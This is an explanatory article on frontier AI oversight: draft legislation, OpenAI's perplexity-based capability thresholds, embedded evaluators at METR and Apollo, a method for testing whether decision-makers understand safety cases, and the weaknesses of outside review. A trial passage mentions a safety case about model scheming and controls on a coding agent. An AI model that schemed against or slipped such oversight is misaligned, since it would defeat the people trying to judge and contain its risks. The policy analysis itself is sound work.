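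Under the bill that Anthropic had drafted by then, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

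This bill fills the fourth role but puts the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of nuclear licensing. The word "imminent" could also exclude many risks. In the earlier misuse example, novices needed 90 days to have even a small chance of success, so a model could substantially raise the yearly risk even when no particular attack is close. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

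On 30 November Amodei published a broader outline. State agencies or licensed third parties would test models. The authorities could block a model's training or release if its capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in its safeguards. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. They would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules and passed the tests.

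Anthropic had done some of this itself. InfoCom reports that the company had begun to assess the risks of training and using models internally, and had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also planned to try a 14-day waiting period, which it can shorten or drop. That is about a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants in law. Some critics want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed banning AI "too powerful for humans to control".

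### OpenAI's capability limits

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing common capability thresholds, with monitoring as the first test.

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text that actually came next)

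If the model gave the next two pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Developers already calculate this measure, but it would be hard to write into a shared rule because it depends on which text the model has to predict and how the developer divides that text into pieces. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures over time, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A company could therefore cross a threshold without outsiders being able to tell.

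The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers. It does not specify who would judge the proof, how the limits would be enforced, or what governments would do. OpenAI acknowledges that applying such standards will take some judgement, which makes it more important who the judge is. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the proposal as a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

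### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work within a company and see much of what its staff see. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give them access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started work on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but cannot veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological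 weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Under them, OpenAI often approves each member of the outside team and can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

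OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. A gradual start is reasonable for a company with secrets worth stealing. But thezvi is right that these terms may satisfy the White House accord and still fall short of the access Altman promised.

OpenAI's programme can have produced little by the start of December. Apollo's assessment is due to last four months, so it would end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest. More has been published about Anthropic. METR's list of publications includes reviews of two sections of the August Risk Report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but does not show whether the embedded team wrote them. All these evaluators only review, so a company could still train a model that one of them had concluded was too dangerous to train.

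### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A thorough review can have little effect if the person who accepts the risk does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether that person does. They worry that developers are under growing time pressure and that software can now write a convincing safety case, so having one no longer shows that anyone understands it.

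The method produces two documents. One is an "Understanding Basis", a safety case that specialists write in the Assurance 2.0 style with some added analyses. In one of these analyses, they identify simplifications and judge whether each is "true enough" for the decision. For instance, the tank calculation assumes the wall either holds the petrol or leaks. That may be good enough for a decision about large spills, but not if a few litres would spoil the town's drinking water.

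The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", which claims that their understanding is sufficient for this particular decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong, and why this is the right decision to be making at all. For each of these, the decision-maker should have five abilities. Applied to the tank's safety argument, they might look like this:

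| Ability | What the depot's director should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the failure rates lead to one escape in 10,000 years |
| Explain | Tell a neighbour in plain words why the tank is safe enough |
| Predict | Work out what a faster pump would do to the risk |
| Challenge | Notice that a test with the lever does not move the float |
| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change if the wall leaked more often |

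The director does not have to understand everything. They can rely on an engineer's judgement if they record where they have done so and why the engineer deserves their trust. They also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. It is probably harmless if they don't know how the factory makes the float, but if they don't know whether the alarm and the shut-off share a sensor, they have a reason to find out or to withhold approval. Some tests are deliberately difficult and might require the director to defend the case without help from software, or to respond to a plausible machine-written argument that contains a mistake.

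### What the trial showed

Four people tried the method over 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. Some played the specialists and others the decision-maker. The company wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, so the team began with Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming. They found it of little use to a customer because it relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp would not get with the model, and concerned harm far larger than RobotCorp's limit of $10 million.

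The team then confined the agent to product development and added controls. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in further controls and evidence. This suggests that the method can change a plan before anyone has committed to it. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of an analysis they had worked on, and a chief executive reading a summary would presumably have more.

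But the team devised the tests of understanding and never took them themselves. They had no evidence about how well the new controls worked, and no comparison with people making the same decision in the usual way. The trial therefore cannot show that someone who passes the tests would make a better decision. Barrett and colleagues also leave a practical problem unsolved. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each can honestly record that they trust the next, even though only the engineers know what the safety case assumes.

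Even a perfect test would not account for motive. A director can understand exactly why a tank is over its limit and still keep it in use because closing it costs too much.

### The problems of outside judgement

An outside evaluator has less reason than the company to approve a profitable model, but may not see enough of the company to judge the model. Private interviews matter because employees know which questions the company's documents leave out. Wider access also increases the risk of theft, since every outsider with a company computer is another target for thieves. METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. This risk justifies strict security around evaluators, but it doesn't justify letting a company choose which employees they may interview.

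Time is just as short. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, so the investigators had to check it.

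Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right if an audit means reading everything, but reviewing single arguments is more feasible. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so six full-time evaluators could do roughly three reviews of that size every two months. They would have to choose the most important parts, as ONR's inspectors do, and finish in time. METR's reviews of the August Risk Report appeared more than three months after the last events the report covered, which is longer than the waiting period in Amodei's proposal.

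The most familiar objection to evaluators is that developers may pay them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

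A developer that chooses its reviewers can also choose among their results. Suppose a model has a fatal flaw, and each reviewer independently has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. A single review would miss the flaw 20 per cent of the time. If the developer commissions five reviews and can publish only one, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one misses the flaw and gives it a favourable result to publish (1 − 0.8⁵). If it has to publish the same five reviews in full, the chance that they all miss the flaw is about 0.03 per cent (0.2⁵).

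British nuclear companies also pay most of the costs of their regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). But a company that dislikes ONR's conclusion cannot hire a different regulator, and it cannot start the reactor without ONR's permission.
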